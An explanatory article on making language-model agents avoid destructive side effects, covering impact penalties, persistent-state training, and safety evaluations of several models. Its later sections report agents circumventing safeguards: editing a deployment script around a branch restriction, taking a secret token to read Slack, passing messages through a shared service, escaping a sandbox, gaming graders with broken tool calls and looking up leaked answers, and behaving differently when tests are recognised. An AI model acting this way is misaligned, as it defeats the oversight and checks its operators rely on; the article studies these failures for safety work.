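Researchers worked on this problem before language models could use a shell, mostly with simple agents in small simulated worlds. They wanted a general penalty that would discourage damage without requiring a list of every fragile object. Three of their proposals differ in whose options the penalty protects, and each can backfire.

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues that used the vase and the omelette, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x → s) be 1 if the agent can get from situation x to situation s immediately, 0 if it never can, and something in between if it takes time. The penalty is the average, over all situations s, of

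max(0, R(baseline → s) − R(now → s)).

Deleting `build` barely changes which situations the agent can still reach, because it can compile the code again. Deleting the only copy of `data` makes every situation that includes the dataset unreachable, so the penalty is large.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers irreversible changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it. The corresponding mistake in a coding task would be to revert the user's new shipping fee because it differs from the original.

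Krakovna and colleagues also considered a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start. Under that baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without its help. Their preferred version compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, which removes both incentives. A grader for language-model agents can do something similar by logging the agent's changes separately from the user's.

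Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, replaces the huge set of situations with a smaller set of auxiliary goals. For each goal, the trainer estimates how well the agent could pursue it after taking an action and after waiting instead. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. The agent is therefore penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which discourages it from collecting more power than the task needs.

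The same rule can penalise useful work. Installing a missing library increases what the agent can do, so it may be penalised as much as deleting one. Because the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, the agent can also delete a colleague's dataset without penalty if none of the auxiliary goals depends on it. With a large enough λ, waiting becomes the best action, as in the arithmetic above.

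*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2022), gives the acting agent extra reward according to how well other agents could pursue their likely goals in the state it leaves behind. This comes closest to capturing why losing `data` matters, since the person harmed is the colleague who needs the dataset tomorrow. But the trainer has to guess what other people will want, and the extra reward doesn't account for any goal the trainer leaves out.

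Rewarding an agent for improving other people's prospects can also encourage it to do favours that nobody asked for. It might reorganise a colleague's files, for example, because it estimates that the new layout would help. The trainer can avoid this by counting only losses, so that the agent gains nothing from unrequested improvements.

### Declaring what each tool can do

Nobody can calculate reachability over every possible state of a company's servers, so recent work on language-model agents uses simpler rules. Kovalenko and Redchych, who cite relative reachability as a forerunner, use a simulated office called EffectWorld, which has 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists. They label each tool by whether it computes something without touching any state, reads state, changes state in a way that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts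 as irreversible because someone may have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

A program then replays the agent's actions and checks them against three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, must read a record before changing it, and must not repeat an action that would produce a duplicate, such as creating an event. These checks need no human labels and no second model to judge the results. On the main test set, one untrained four-billion-parameter model deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times.

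Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model on recorded examples of good behaviour, with a scripted user to confirm or clarify. Its task success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Its caution carried over less well than its ability to complete tasks. The model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, so it asked much less often when the names changed. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. No version of the model learned to ask which person the user meant in new tasks with ambiguous contacts.

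Kovalenko and Redchych also trained models to avoid specific bad actions, such as deleting a record without asking. This gave no improvement over further training on good examples. In Li and Shi's shell experiment, by contrast, the penalised model ran far fewer destructive commands. The training methods may explain the difference. Li and Shi penalised the agent for its own actions during reinforcement learning, while Kovalenko and Redchych used prepared examples of mistakes that their model might rarely have made. Both teams used small models, so neither result is strong evidence about a model like GPT-5.6.

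Penalizing an agent for deleting files can teach it to stop, but reinforcement learning can't reward a useful question that the agent never asks. Trainers may get better results by first showing the agent examples of good questions, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when they are worth asking.

Effect labels already exist outside research. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. However, Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools that found such labels common but too coarse to show what a call does. Trainers who want to rely on effect labels will probably have to write more specific ones, which takes a few lines per tool.

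## Training on state that persists between tasks

A trainer can also keep the machine after a rollout and give the agent a follow-up task on it. If the agent deleted `data` in the first task, the folder is still missing in the second, and the agent may fail because of it. A follow-up task can therefore reveal damage that nobody listed in advance, whereas planting an invented colleague's files requires somebody to decide beforehand what to protect.

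Robotics researchers worked on persistent state long before language models used a shell, because they cannot replace a workshop with a fresh copy after each attempt.

### Robots that reset their own surroundings

Reinforcement learning normally returns the agent to a starting state after every attempt. This takes one command in a simulator, but with a real robot, a person may have to walk over and put everything back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Two policies (rules for choosing actions) take turns. One learns the task, and the other learns to restore the starting state.

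The reset policy also provides a safety check. It learns an estimate, Q_reset(s, a), of how well it could return the robot to the starting state if the robot took action a in situation s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset would work. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the program cancels the action before the task policy takes it and hands control to the reset policy. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed several times.

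In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where a robot could push a puck out of its own reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A coding agent could similarly estimate how likely it is to recover a folder before running `rm -rf data`. But it would need experience of failed recoveries to estimate this well, so some training runs would have to include real losses.

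Eysenbach and colleagues also tried training without any resets, on a task where the agent had to catch a ball in a cup. Once the agent had caught the ball, it earned the most by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch and failed when the ball started below the cup. Agents that work on software have the same problem, since they can't practise fixing a bug they have already fixed.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish with resets at intervals from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both learned much less well at the longer intervals. Changing how the algorithm estimates future reward fixed the problem for the cheetah, which only has to keep running, but didn't help the fish, which has to leave its goal before it can practise reaching it again.

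The gap was larger on harder tasks. A robot arm learned to insert a peg perfectly with frequent resets, but the methods designed for rare resets scored at most 0.02 out of 1. Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets keep an agent near the start and the goal, while an agent without them drifts into unhelpful situations and spends its training there.

The agents that did learn without frequent resets coped better with unfamiliar starting positions. In a task about moving a mug around a table, random starting positions reduced the conventionally trained agent's performance by 37.4%, compared with 2% and 14.3% for two agents trained with rare resets. This is only one simple task, but it is a reason to expect some benefit from training on machines that keep state from earlier tasks.

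### How a group of rollouts can reward the damage

Language-model training adds a difficulty of its own. Many trainers score each rollout against others on the same task, using the advantage from the first section:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

This goes wrong when one rollout changes the state that the next one starts from.

Suppose four rollouts run one after another on a single database. Each has to write a report of sales minus refunds and then import a batch of new orders. The first clears some temporary files to make room and succeeds. The second writes its report, runs out of space during the import, drops the `refunds` table, and also succeeds. The third and fourth can't write their reports because the table is gone.

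The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (The sample standard deviation, which the earlier example used, would give ±0.87.) Training on these advantages makes dropping the table more likely. It also discourages whatever the last two rollouts did, even if they looked for a backup and told the user that the table was missing.

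Dropping the table raised the second rollout's advantage from 0 to +1. If the agent had found space elsewhere, all four rollouts would have passed and every advantage would have been zero. Instead, the later rollouts failed, which lowered the mean. An exam graded on a curve has the same flaw, because a student can get a better grade by spoiling other people's papers. Training can reinforce dropping the table even if the agent didn't intend to make the other rollouts fail.

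Averaging over more data won't remove the problem, because the damage always affects later rollouts. Shuffling the rollouts only changes which ones are affected.

A trainer can avoid the group comparison by using a critic, a second model that estimates the expected reward from the current situation. A good critic would predict failure once `refunds` was missing, so the third and fourth rollouts would have advantages near 0 instead of −1. But the second rollout still wouldn't be penalised if its reward were counted only up to the end of its own task.

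In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent with a critic and let state persist between tasks. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so their system only returns to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can carry over. Some tasks also require the agent to prepare the phone first and clean up afterwards, for instance by deleting a file it created. The agent moves to the next phase only when it has completed the current one.

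On eight tasks across 16 phones, the agent improved at both preparation and cleanup. It did about as well on the main tasks as an agent trained with standard resets. The team still needed occasional full resets, because without them finished tasks could stay finished and leave the agent nothing to do. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to clean up when the task requires it, but the team didn't measure damage outside the required cleanup.

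### Forking a system that has already seen use

Trainers can keep the group comparison if each rollout gets its own copy of a used system. The procedure has six steps.

1. Let an agent work on a machine until it has built up files, notes and some mistakes.
2. Save a snapshot of everything, including the agent's conversation history.
3. Make one copy for each rollout in the group, with the same copy-on-write methods that operators use for deployed agents.
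4. Run the first task in every copy and keep what it leaves behind.
5. Run the same follow-up task in every copy.
6. Combine the two results into one reward and compare the rollouts.

In the database example, all four rollouts now start with a `refunds` table and a nearly full disk. Suppose the second rollout drops the table again and the others find space elsewhere. The follow-up task is to retrieve last month's refunds, which is impossible only in the second copy. The comparison table shows both arrangements. In the forked version, the first task and the follow-up each count for half the reward.

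| Rollout | Reward on one shared database | Advantage | Reward on separate copies with a follow-up | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clears temporary files | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2, drops `refunds` | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1.73 |
| 3, careful | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4, careful | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |

Training on persistent state at scale therefore also depends on disposable copies. The state persists between tasks inside each copy, and the trainer deletes all the copies at the end.

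*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed a theoretical forerunner of this reward, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. The designer must choose a range of future tasks instead of defining every side effect. The choice matters because a follow-up task about refunds won't reveal that the agent also deleted a mail archive. The trainer should therefore draw follow-up tasks from a wide pool and keep the agent from knowing which one comes next.

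The follow-up also has to remain possible after the agent completes the first task correctly. If the first task was to delete an old calendar entry, the follow-up can't be to find out when that meeting takes place. This rules out many combinations. Meta researchers started with 160 existing tasks that change the state of a simulated phone, and had to leave out 65 when they arranged the tasks into compatible sequences.

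A failed follow-up doesn't prove that the first rollout caused damage. Suppose 5% of rollouts do damage that always makes the follow-up fail, and the agent also fails 30% of follow-ups on an intact system. Damage then accounts for only about 15% of the failures. A script that checks whether last month's refunds are still there would indicate damage much more reliably than an agent that sometimes gets the sum wrong. Where a script can't check for the damage, the trainer can run the follow-up several times from each final state.

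### What agents have learned from long sequences

Some recent simulations have events that continue while the agent works. *ARE* (2025) describes Meta's platform for building them. Its clock runs independently of the agent and the user. *Gaia2* (2026) uses the platform to test assistants on simulated phones, where a message can arrive while the model is still thinking. Gaia2 was originally a benchmark in which every task started from the same saved state, so events continued during a task but no changes carried over to the next one.

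Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, removed those resets and trained on tasks of the same kind. Human annotators wrote and checked 27,000 new tasks, set in simulated worlds separate from those in the test. For each training example, the model first worked through a series of tasks until its session held about 100,000 tokens. The team then saved the session and the simulated phone, made eight copies and had the model attempt six more tasks in each. Only about a quarter of the earlier tasks had succeeded, so the saved state contained many of the model's own mistakes.

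The reward for each task except the last was

R = 0.85 × (result of this task) + 0.15 × (average result of the later tasks)

This gives the agent a weak reason to leave things in good order. If a destructive shortcut makes the current task 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, training discourages it only when it lowers the average success of later tasks by more than about 57 points. If current and later tasks had equal weight, a loss of just over 10 points would be enough. But later results depend on many things besides the current task, so giving them more weight also makes the reward noisier.

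The trained model did much better in long sessions. Froger and colleagues tested it on up to 40 software tasks in a row, a type of task it hadn't seen in this training. It solved 42.0%, compared with 25.6% before training and 24.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same phone tasks. It also averaged 2.7 rounds of testing per task, compared with about 1.1 for the other two versions.

Most of this improvement came from practising with a long history. A model trained on single tasks that followed the same saved sessions solved 41.3%, compared with 42.0% for the full method. Removing the reward for later tasks from the full method lowered its score to 39.1%. Scores on the two phone tests also fell by about two points, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the team calls this limited evidence.

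The results measure success and don't count destructive actions. The software test also checked out a fresh copy of the code before every task, so damaged code couldn't carry over. The conversation and the agent's home directory did persist, and they could cause problems in later tasks. On the phone tasks, one agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across three leading models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had every record.

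Delayed damage is easier to see in a simulated business. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), agents bought produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that didn't receive their full order bought less in the following weeks. The agent could prevent this by paying extra to cover any shortfall.

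For training, Bansal and colleagues restored a morning from an archived run and had a model continue from it four times. All four continuations had the same history and faced the same random events, so none had an easier quarter. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the archived run and 0 otherwise.

They then tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. The trained version withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained version. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained version. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. The two versions recognised the effects of empty shelves about equally often, which suggests that training mainly made the model's actions more consistent.

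Recognising a delayed consequence often wasn't enough for stronger models either. Nine leading models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in 21.4% of the quarters where this could happen. They made the connection and protected all the customers within three days in only 3.7%. A trainer who wants an agent to protect files should therefore grade its actions, since an agent may describe a risk correctly and still go ahead.

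Bansal and colleagues also found that very large penalties can reinforce poor runs. In one version the reward was profit in dollars, and a crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss. One crash lowered the group's average so much that the other three runs had large positive advantages, even when their profit was thousands of dollars below the archived run's. Over the first four training updates, the share of runs that finished fell to 69%, compared with 94% under the pass-or-fail reward. A huge penalty for deleting a database could similarly reinforce mediocre behaviour in the group's other rollouts.

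### Training on live users

Real users already have projects that persist, so a company could train on their work instead of simulating it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; covered by AI Beat in March 2026) describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours, and then users get the new version.

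In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit survives is a natural follow-up test, but Cursor usually receives this feedback within an hour, so it would miss the deletion of a file that the user needs a week later.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer could get a penalty for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. As with the large penalties in the previous section, avoiding a risky attempt led to a higher reward than making it, and nothing in the reward counteracted this by encouraging Composer to edit.

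Without intervention, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate, though it hasn't published the new formula. Banning questions would have been the wrong correction, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Composer also learned to avoid being graded by making a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Persistent training has a similar weakness, because trainers often excuse runs that end in an infrastructure failure. Beechey and colleagues do this so that the agent isn't penalised for a faulty phone. If an agent can cause the crash itself, the trainer needs to check whether it did before excusing the run.

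Live training also makes forking difficult. A user makes each request once, on one machine, and won't want four agents to attempt it there. To make four attempts elsewhere, the company would have to copy the user's system, which may contain passwords, private messages and customers' records. The user can agree to share their own code but may have no right to share a customer's address or a colleague's work.

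Consent to training is also different from consent to testing an unfinished model. A company should ask for each separately, and someone who declines should still be able to use a stable version. Simulated systems avoid most of these problems, but they are less realistic. Jackson and colleagues say the person using the computer is much harder to simulate than the computer.

### When state persists by accident

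A trainer also has to stop state from passing between rollouts that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the company's training runs shared an internal service whose contents outlived individual rollouts. Agents began using it as an unauthorised message board. This kind of communication became more common over the course of one training run and later played a part in a serious security incident. OpenAI responded by further isolating workloads from one another, tightening network controls and increasing monitoring.

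This is a strong argument for keeping persistent state inside each copy. The agent should find its own files from the previous task, but nothing from another rollout unless the trainer put it there. Otherwise agents can pass each other answers, and their rewards no longer reflect their own work.

Persistence can spread cheating even within one session. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake left reference solutions where agents could find them. By the third task, agents were solving every task by looking up the answers. The same flaw had not shown up in separate runs, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered.

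### The cost of checking the environments

Training on long sequences takes more computing. Froger and colleagues' full method used about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for single-task training on the same tasks. The effort of checking the environments may be harder to control, because it takes skilled people who understand each task.

Anthropic has said that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and incorrect settings. It returned them to use only after repairs.

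Some flawed environments still got through. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some of them, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. After the security incidents that summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review.

To study the effects of bad training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

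Long sequences make such flaws harder to avoid. If one task in ten is flawed and the flaws are independent, a sequence of six has a 47% chance of containing at least one. Real flaws probably cluster in certain environments, so the true figure could be lower. But when state persists, a single flaw can spoil every task that follows it. For example, a broken import in the second task might leave the database incomplete, and the agent would lose reward in the fifth task for damage it didn't cause.

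Before training, someone should run a known-correct solution through the whole sequence and confirm that every follow-up task still passes. They should then run a version that succeeds at the first task but drops a table, and confirm that it earns less reward.

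## Testing whether caution carries over to live systems

An agent rewarded for being careful in training may be careful only there. Kovalenko and Redchych's model, for instance, asked for confirmation much less often once its tools had new names. A developer therefore needs to test the agent in situations it didn't train on before letting it act on anything people depend on.

### GPT-6 Astra's office tests

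OpenAI's office tests of Astra used ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but there was always a safe way to finish the task, so the agent never had to choose between finishing it and avoiding harm.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred, so lower is better.

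| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
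| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Some categories have higher rates than the total, so each category probably has its own set of tasks.

For preventing destructive actions, adding the written policy worked as well as switching to the newer model, Astra. The policy cut the rate from 2.9% to 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 0.0% for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, without retraining. For misaligned outcomes overall, switching to Astra mattered more. Astra's rate without the policy was 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with it, and adding the policy helped Astra only slightly.

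An operator who can't retrain a model should therefore still write a policy. But a policy works only if it is in the prompt, and a developer can leave it out of a new product, whereas caution from training remains when the prompt changes. Policies and training also depend on each other, since OpenAI trained Astra to follow such policies.

These results don't show which part of Astra's training made the difference, because OpenAI changed several parts at once. Astra is also a more capable model, which may help it tell similar resources apart. The table doesn't include completion rates, so an agent that stalled on every task would get a perfect score.

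OpenAI built two other tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. Both begin just after the agent has run into a barrier during a task. In one, Auto-review has rejected a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In the other, the barrier is part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

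The two situations are similar, yet Astra's rate was zero in one and 19% in the other, so a perfect score on one kind of barrier is weak evidence about another. UK AISI found a comparable gap in simulated security exercises, where Astra acted outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

### Replaying real work with imitated tools

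Deployment simulation uses recorded tasks instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for chat. OpenAI takes a random sample of real conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. OpenAI later checks the forecast by repeating the count on the new model's real conversations.

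The simulation's forecasts have been useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with tests built from difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

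The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator and falsely present this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in users' requests mattered less.

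Those differences are a bigger problem for agents, because tool calls read and change state outside the conversation. If the new agent runs a command that the old one never ran, there is no recorded response to give it. Letting it run the command on the live system could cause the very damage the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, with four aids:

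- a container holding the code as it was at the time, including untracked files, where the simulator can run local commands
- the original session, so that identical calls get identical responses, including any failures
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what real responses look like
- read-only connections to network services

Suppose the agent runs some tests, lists the company's cloud machines and tries to delete one. The simulator can run the tests in the container and get the list through a read-only connection, but it has to make up the response to the deletion. The developer can see that the agent chose to delete the machine, and the real machine is unaffected. Everything after that point depends partly on the made-up response, so the simulation is better at measuring the agent's decisions than their consequences.

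The aids make simulated sessions much more realistic. OpenAI measures realism by giving a judge model a real session and a simulated one and having it pick the real one. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later release tests, the judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

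These figures are averages over all kinds of work. Deletions are rare, so a simulator could imitate them badly with little effect on its average. A developer who cares about destructive actions should measure realism separately for the sessions that contain them.

In the simulation of internal coding work, which covered 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34, about 53% fewer. These counts are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 30% to 70%, which means the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

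Although the total was lower, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy. The agent at PocketOS also used a credential it had found, so the lower total doesn't rule out that kind of accident.

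The monitor that assigns these flags relies on the agent's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. This is less of a concern for deletions, since OpenAI found that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive behaviour from the actions alone.

### Anthropic's two tests of destructive behaviour

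Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the agent takes over a half-finished task on a simulated production system. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short and no human is available to help. Another model supplies all the tool responses.

The agent can fail by taking a destructive action or by being "ineffective", which means refusing or giving up before looking properly for a safe solution. Both are scored, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%.

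*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. The 0.8% matches the sum of Anthropic's two figures, so these are total failure rates. They include runs in which the agent gave up too early as well as runs in which it took destructive actions, so Opus 4.5's rate of destructive actions may be lower than 25.0%.

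Anthropic's other test uses real coding sessions from inside the company in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced a Git operation without permission. Researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action, had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next action, and used a judge model to classify that choice as destructive or not. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

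The choice of sessions can bias this comparison. If every session came from Opus 4.6's failures, almost any other model would look better, so Anthropic used failures from both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set.

Neither test measures how often Mythos Preview destroys something in ordinary work. The 0.3% comes from scenarios designed to provoke destructive actions, and the 18% to 25% comes from moments when a model had already gone wrong. To estimate the rate in ordinary work, a developer would also need to know how often such moments occur. For example, if one session in 2,000 reached such a moment and the agent then did damage 20% of the time, there would be one destructive action in 10,000 sessions.

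Later Claude models have improved unevenly. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview in its behavioural tests, and says Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively. Mythos 5 also attacked real systems during security exercises, so good overall results didn't rule out serious misbehaviour in another setting. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better when Anthropic simulated one of those incidents.

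### What a zero means

Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without destroying anything. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A developer who tested 20 such agents would expect about one of them to get a perfect score. By the usual 95% standard, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. An agent with a 1% failure rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 tasks.

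For any large number of trials n, the limit is approximately 3/n.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Repeated runs of the same scenario add less evidence than the same number of runs on different scenarios. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 30 trials. The highest plausible rate is then almost 10%.

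OpenAI doesn't say how many runs produced Astra's 0.0% rate of destructive actions. If every model had the same number of runs, there were at least 170 per model, the smallest number that can give both of the published rates of 2.4% and 2.9% after rounding. With 170 runs, a true rate of up to 1.7% would still be plausible for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had five failures and Astra none, and a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time even if the two models were equally destructive. With thousands of runs, the same percentages would be strong evidence of improvement.

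Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that an agent is reliable across settings. More trials narrow the range of plausible failure rates only for the kind of task tested. Even 30,000 runs without a failure in an email application would be little evidence of how the agent behaves with a cloud account.

Even a large simulation can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. For example, if only 1% of sessions involve deleting anything, a developer could run 30,000 trials on those sessions alone. If none failed, the highest plausible failure rate would be 0.01% in those sessions,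 or one in a million across all sessions. This works only if the developer can tell which sessions are risky, and a session that seemed harmless could still end in a deletion.

### When the agent recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. The tests were often recognisable from obvious clues, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

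Replaying real conversations removes most of these clues. On all three of the team's measures of awareness, simulated chats were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The gap was larger for coding agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so the suspicions it wrote down don't explain its improvement, though unwritten ones might.

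Conventional tests have a worse problem, because the model may suspect it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. All Things How reports that fewer than 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's standard audit of Opus 4.7 mention evaluation, but that the rate is higher in the simulated test of destructive actions.

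A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let m be the failure rate in the test and a the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test. If the agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the other runs is

m / (1 − a).

With m = 0.3% and a = 80%, the rate is 1.5%, five times the published figure. Awareness also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. If the agent recognises half of 300 clean trials as tests, only the other 150 are informative, and the highest plausible rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

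A test can also exaggerate the danger, because an agent that believes nothing is real may be more careless in a simulation than it would be at work. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this explains Astra's behaviour in its simulated security exercises, where Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested just by adding a safety margin.

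Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more direct approach, in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then repeated some of the tests. If an agent becomes more destructive when this is done, its normal score probably made it look more cautious than it is. However, changing a model's internal activity may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

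### A trial on real but recoverable state

The remaining option is to let the agent work on a system that people use and can repair if the agent damages it. The agent may still suspect a test, but if it wrongly decides that the system is fake, the developer has found the mistake that would cause damage after release.

For example, the online shop could use its catalogue for next season, which three employees edit every day and customers can't see yet. Before the trial, the operator should test the backup by restoring the catalogue from it, and keep the backup's credentials away from the agent. The operator should also block the agent's access to email, payments and outside networks, and get the three employees' consent. The instructions shouldn't mention the backup, because an agent that knows about it could reasonably take more risks, but they shouldn't claim that there is no backup either.

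The possible loss is small, and the operator can estimate it in advance. If the agent damages the catalogue in 1% of 300 tasks and each repair takes three people 20 minutes, the repairs for the whole trial take three person-hours. The operator should also count destructive commands that the system blocked, since another system might let them through.

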